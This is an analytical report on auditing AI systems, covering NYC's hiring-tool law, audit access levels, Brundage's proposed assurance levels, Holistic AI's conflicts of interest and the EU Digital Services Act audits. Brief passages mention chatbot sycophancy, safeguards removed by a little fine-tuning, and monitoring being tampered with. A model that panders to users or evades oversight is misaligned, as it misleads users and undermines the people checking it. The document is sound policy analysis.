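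A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When the staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which would at least let officials see a tool working instead of reading a table about it.

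### The case for deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that audits that rely only on queries miss too much. Queries can reveal failures, but no finite number of good answers can rule out others. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for the worst case instead of guessing. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether harmful abilities come back. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed a language model's safeguards.

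Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor is checking whether a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. One with internal access can test whether the model's internal states distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they do not, the model probably cannot pander in this way. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for reading internal states are still imperfect, so the strength of this evidence depends on how reliable the method is.

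Cen and Alur (2024) defend the simpler approach, black-box access, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They call it the minimum for an informative audit, and argue that it works on any type of model, avoids some of the risks of deeper access and shows how the system would behave in practice. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because the access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. An auditor can calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio without its parameters, but queries alone cannot support the much broader claim that a chatbot will never help anyone build a weapon.

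Casper and colleagues also suggest how an audit could be both deep and independent. Outside auditors could run any test they liked on the developer's own servers without being able to copy the model, or they could work on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. If either arrangement works, confidentiality is a weak reason for leaving Level 7 to insiders. But designing a remote system that is both flexible and secure is still a research problem, and developers have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it.

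### General-purpose models and agents

The seven levels suit a model that makes one kind of prediction that someone can later check. They fit less well even at MindBridge, where some of the algorithms look for unusual transactions without learning from labelled examples, so there is no obvious y. They fit a general-purpose chatbot worse still. A request to draft a rejection letter has no single correct outcome, and there is no single L because developers train such models in several stages with different goals.

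A vendor also cannot offer Level 7 access if it builds its ranking tool on a language model rented from another company, because it does not have the model's parameters. And if the tool is an agent that can email applicants as well as rank them, much of the risk lies in its instructions, filters and permissions, which the notation does not cover.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, has proposed a different scheme for the companies that build the most capable models. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported the launch of his nonprofit institute, AVERI. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute aims to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". On the same day, he announced a long paper with co-authors from dozens of organisations, some of which assess AI models and would gain from more auditing.

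*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the whole company. An auditor who approves the company's best-known product may miss a riskier model that only its staff use. The company may change a filter or add a tool the following week, making the findings out of date. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it as part of an agent that carries out many steps. Safeguards on the public product don't help if someone steals the model and runs it without them.

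They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, safety records and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
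| AAL-3 | Years | All models, and authority to examine anything | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Koshiyama's levels measure what an auditor may see. The AALs also cover how long the auditor stays and how much the auditor must take the company's word. They also reverse the earlier pairing of deeper access with insiders, by requiring more independence as access deepens. This principle is better for a third-party audit industry, but so far it is mostly a plan. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues put the best existing practice at AAL-1, and conceded that some fields would not count work at that level as an audit. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a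 near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

Interest in such audits grew quickly during 2026. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry plans in the United States. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, likens the future auditors to financial accounting firms, much as Kazim does. But frontier systems are changing faster than the techniques for evaluating them, as Krywko reported in September in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

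*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies agreed with the White House in December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The term "external safety auditor" could cover both someone who spends three weeks sending queries to a model and a team that spends years inside the company with access to everything.

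## Who pays the auditor: Holistic AI's business and the question of independence

The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, no matter how much of the system the auditor can see. Holistic AI has a further conflict of interest because it also sells software for controlling the risks it audits for.

### From auditing firm to software company

In 2022 Behrens introduced Holistic AI as an "algorithm auditing company". By December 2024 the company was calling itself the maker of "the leading AI governance platform for the enterprise" in a press release. The platform finds and inventories a client's AI projects, assesses their technical and legal risks, recommends ways to reduce those risks and monitors the systems afterwards. Audits had become one of the jobs of the company's policy and legal team, and what the team learned from them helped shape the product.

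Allegis Group, an American staffing company, uses the platform to help manage its AI. In Holistic AI's *Auditing Wikipedia Under the Digital Services Act*, a senior IT leader at Allegis says the platform gives the company a better view of where it uses AI. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that operates Wikipedia, bought an audit because EU law required an outsider's opinion. The conflict arises if one client buys both, because Holistic AI would then audit a company whose AI it helps manage.

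An auditor's owners can have interests of their own, but the 2024 press release names no investors. It lists the company's membership of start-up programmes at Microsoft and Nvidia, but membership does not mean that either company invested. Reports of $200 million or $300 million in funding for "Holistic AI" concern an unrelated Paris start-up that shared the name and later became H.

### Diagnosis and self-review

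In Kazim's medical model, the assessor who proposes a remedy also declares the system assured afterwards. According to ICAEW, he told the accountants' conference in 2025 that the result was being able to say "we took remedial actions". It is not clear whether "we" meant the client or the assessor, and the difference matters. Accountants use the term "self-review threat" for the risk to an auditor's judgement when the auditor assesses work it advised on or carried out.

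The ranking tool that selected 40% of men and 30% of women had an impact ratio of 0.75. Suppose the assessor finds that the tool penalises career breaks and recommends reducing the penalty. The vendor retrains the tool, which now selects 190 of the 500 men (38%) and 160 of the 500 women (32%). The ratio rises to 0.84, above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule of thumb. The assessor now has a reason to stop testing, because further tests might show that the advice was bad. An assessor who had not given the advice would be freer to ask whether the tool now rejects more qualified applicants, or whether women gained at the expense of some other group.

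Financial auditors face a milder version of this problem every year. When they find an error in the accounts, they tell the directors, who correct it, and the auditors then give a clean opinion. This is a normal part of an audit, but auditors may not do the client's own work, such as keeping the books. By that standard, Kazim's procedure is acceptable if the assessor points out the problem and the vendor decides how to solve it. It is harder to defend if the assessor designs the solution. The platform makes the problem worse, because if a client used it, the auditor would be relying on monitoring by its own product.

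The best defence of the medical model is that an audit should lead to faults being fixed. Rejected applicants gain nothing from an accurate report if the biased tool stays in use, and whoever found the fault may be the best person to fix it. Few firms have the skill to find or fix such faults, so a strict ban on auditors giving advice could leave a small vendor with a list of failures and nobody to help.

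But patients have a strong reason to choose a careful doctor, because they suffer if the doctor is wrong. When a company pays for an audit of an AI hiring tool, job applicants bear most of the harm from a mistake. Rules are often stricter when other people rely on a medical opinion. For example, aviation authorities require pilots to get their medical certificates from approved examiners.

The argument from scarcity is also weaker than it was in 2022. The UK government now counts hundreds of companies in the British assurance market. Mark Cankett of Deloitte told the 2025 conference that AI assurance could build on accountants' existing standards, which cover independence and conflicts of interest. One firm could diagnose and advise while another gave the final opinion. The second firm would have to learn the system from scratch, which costs money, and there may still be few firms able to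 do the deepest audits. Those problems might justify exceptions for unusual systems, but not for a hiring tool.

### Three rules on independence

Lawmakers have drawn the line between auditing and other work in different places:

| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US, 2002) | Digital Services Act, Article 37 (EU, 2022) | Local Law 144 rules (New York City, 2023) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who it covers | Auditors of listed companies' accounts | Auditors of the largest online platforms and search engines | Auditors of automated hiring and promotion tools |
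| Other work | Bans eight listed kinds of service during the audit relationship, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems and running the client's internal audit | Bans non-audit services related to the matters audited, from 12 months before the audit until 12 months after it | Excludes anyone involved in using, developing or distributing the tool |
| Money | A committee of independent directors hires the auditor and sets the fee | The fee may not depend on the result | The auditor may not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, or work for either as an employee |
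| Time limit | The lead partner must change after five years | Ten consecutive years for the auditing organisation | None |

An employer might use Holistic AI's platform to monitor the ranking tool and then ask Holistic AI to do the yearly bias audit. A rule like the American one would probably forbid this, because continuous monitoring resembles internal audit. A rule like Article 37 would also forbid it, because the monitoring and the audit concern the same matter. New York's rule would probably allow it. A supplier of monitoring software has not developed the tool, and an ordinary fee cannot count as a financial interest, because then nobody could sell an audit. It is unclear under the rule whether advising a vendor on how to retrain its model counts as "developing" it.

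New York therefore has the weakest protection against self-review, and Holistic AI was the most frequent auditor in the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

### New York: auditor or supplier?

In its 2023 case study on the UK government's website, Holistic AI said it used its bias audit platform to conduct "independent, impartial audits". Clients entered their information, a team of auditors assessed the tool, and the company produced and hosted the summary that the employer had to publish. The package also included continuing checks to "prevent, detect and mitigate" bias, so the company was offering both to judge the tool and to help improve it.

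The case study also told potential clients that they could shape how their system "is presented in the report and summary of results". The stated aim was to describe the product accurately, and any auditor needs the client to check the facts. Still, a job applicant reading the summary could not tell how much the client had shaped it.

Holistic AI's current offer is different. According to its *NYC Local Law 144*, the platform cleans the client's data, calculates the impact ratios, recommends remedies and generates the summary. A cautionary note follows: "You may still need a third-party auditor to sign off." The "may" is odd, since the law's requirement for an independent audit appears in the same note. Holistic AI does not explain the change or say whether it still signs off audits for other clients.

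The new arrangement is better for independence because one company prepares the evidence and another judges it. But it puts Holistic AI on the client's side of the audit, leaving other firms to do the third-party work that Kazim's argument depends on.

BABL AI, a rival American firm, has proposed a way for them to do it. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), Lam, Lange and colleagues at the firm call it a criterion audit. The company tests its own system, or pays someone else to, and the auditor checks the evidence against criteria set in advance. For the ranking tool, the criteria might be that the employer calculated the ratio for every group the law names, used suitable data and made someone responsible for the risk of bias. This is closer to financial audit, in which the directors prepare the accounts. Auditors review much less of their own work this way,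 because they designed neither the test nor the remedy.

The disadvantage of a criterion audit is that the auditor depends on tests that someone else ran. If the employer never checked whether the tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and no criterion required that check, the tool could pass even if it does. The audit's value depends on its criteria, so it offers little protection if the client can write them.

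### The Wikipedia audit

Holistic AI carried out its best-known third-party audit, of Wikipedia, under the stricter European rule. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly audit of their compliance. The audit covers areas including complaints, terms of use, transparency and the platform's own assessment of the risks it creates for society. On 16 December 2024, Holistic AI announced the completion of Wikipedia's first audit, a couple of weeks after the Wikimedia Foundation had published the report.

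The auditors considered only what the Wikimedia Foundation itself does and excluded the actions of Wikipedia's volunteers, according to *Policies and risk-mitigation measures on election disinformation by Wikipedia* (Fahy, Trogrlić and colleagues, 2025). This has a legal basis, because the European Commission treats the foundation as Wikipedia's sole operator. But nearly 260,000 volunteers write and moderate the encyclopedia, and the foundation seldom intervenes. Dimi and Michele, who write Wikimedia Europe's policy newsletter, report that the foundation's risk register lists disinformation and harassment as immediate priorities. Volunteers do most of the daily work against both, so the auditors could examine the foundation's rules and safeguards but not most of the moderation.

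The foundation's lawyer Jacob Rogers said that the auditors spoke to volunteers and took time to understand how the community governs itself. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that 17 of the first 19 reports followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than the audit of accounts. For the other two, on Wikipedia and X, KPMG could not tell which standard the auditors had used to reach "reasonable assurance". Readers need to know which standard applied because it guides how an auditor plans the work and decides when there is enough evidence.

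Wikipedia was the only one of the 19 platforms without a negative finding. Holistic AI found that the terms of use were not available in every official EU language, which affected eight countries including Italy and Poland, but judged the breach immaterial. According to *Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"*, an article by Bri, HaeB and colleagues in Wikipedia's community newspaper, Holistic AI recommended that the foundation control the translations instead of leaving them to volunteers, give contact details directly, and consider separate terms for the EU. The foundation promised to make its terms "less US-centric" and the contact details easier to find, but did not agree to write separate terms, which Bri and colleagues took as a refusal.

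Another auditor might have been harsher about the languages. KPMG lists gaps in terms and conditions among the most common causes of negative findings that year, though other platforms' gaps may have been more serious.

The company's marketing makes the audit sound less independent than it may have been. In the press release, Rogers thanked the team for interpreting the DSA "in a way that made it possible" to finish the audit early. Holistic AI's sales page, *Independent Audit under the Digital Services Act*, is headed "How Holistic AI Helped Wikimedia Meet DSA Standards" and quotes him as saying that the team "helped us meet DSA requirements ahead of schedule". Helping a client to comply is advisory work, and Article 37 bars an auditor from selling such help separately around the time of the audit. There is no sign that Wikimedia bought anything except the audit, so this is probably careless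 advertising, though it is awkward for a company that sells independent audits.

### How the other auditors did

Three of the Big Four accountancy firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out the other 17 audits apart from X's. Their established standards did not guarantee rigorous work. In Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, published by the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam, the main complaints are that auditors:

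- skipped obligations that the European Commission was already investigating;
- avoided interpreting the law;
- did little testing of the platforms;
- checked the procedure for assessing risks more than the conclusions;
- avoided judging the algorithms that recommend content.

EY's audit of Facebook shows how a client can end up setting the criteria. EY agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, that it would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Meta's threshold was seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the user for 24 hours. Holznagel found no instance of EY telling Meta that a definition was inadequate.

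EY also declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in other audits. These disclaimers are a serious problem for the argument that law will create demand for algorithm audits. Koshiyama and colleagues cited the DSA as such a law, but the firms doing most of the audits under it would not give assurance on the algorithms.

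Holistic AI avoided at least one of these faults, but Wikipedia was an easier subject. It was the only platform in the first group that had not received a request for information from the Commission, so Holistic AI could not have used an investigation as an excuse. Rogers's remark suggests that Holistic AI did interpret the law, as Holznagel wanted auditors to do, but the client's gratitude is not evidence that the interpretation was correct.

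KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that positive opinions on individual obligations rose from 72% to 79% in the second year, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG is itself a DSA auditor, so it was comparing its own work with its competitors'. Readers can check the counts against the published reports, but they cannot tell from the counts whether platforms had improved or auditors had become more lenient.

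Wikipedia, by contrast, had the highest share of negative opinions in the second round, after having none in the first. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation within the article. A single fault under Article 16, which covers reports of illegal content, could therefore count six times. This may exaggerate the share, but it does not explain why Wikipedia received any negative opinions.

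Holistic AI was probably still the auditor, because Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that only AliExpress and X had changed auditors among the 19 platforms. If it was, the second report is the best evidence that the company will give a paying client bad news. The report also raises doubts about the first audit, unless the faults were new.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one to give negative opinions on a platform's management of risks to society. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission might reach a different view, and then replaced FTI with BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold opinions on many matters under investigation, and it did so. X received no negative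 opinions on individual obligations in the second round, so some of the improvement in KPMG's figures may come from the change of auditor.

Changing auditors is not improper in itself, and as Albert notes, some EU audit rules require it to protect independence. Article 37 limits which firms may do the audit, but it does not stop a platform from replacing a critical auditor with another eligible one. X replaced FTI, and Wikimedia could likewise replace Holistic AI.
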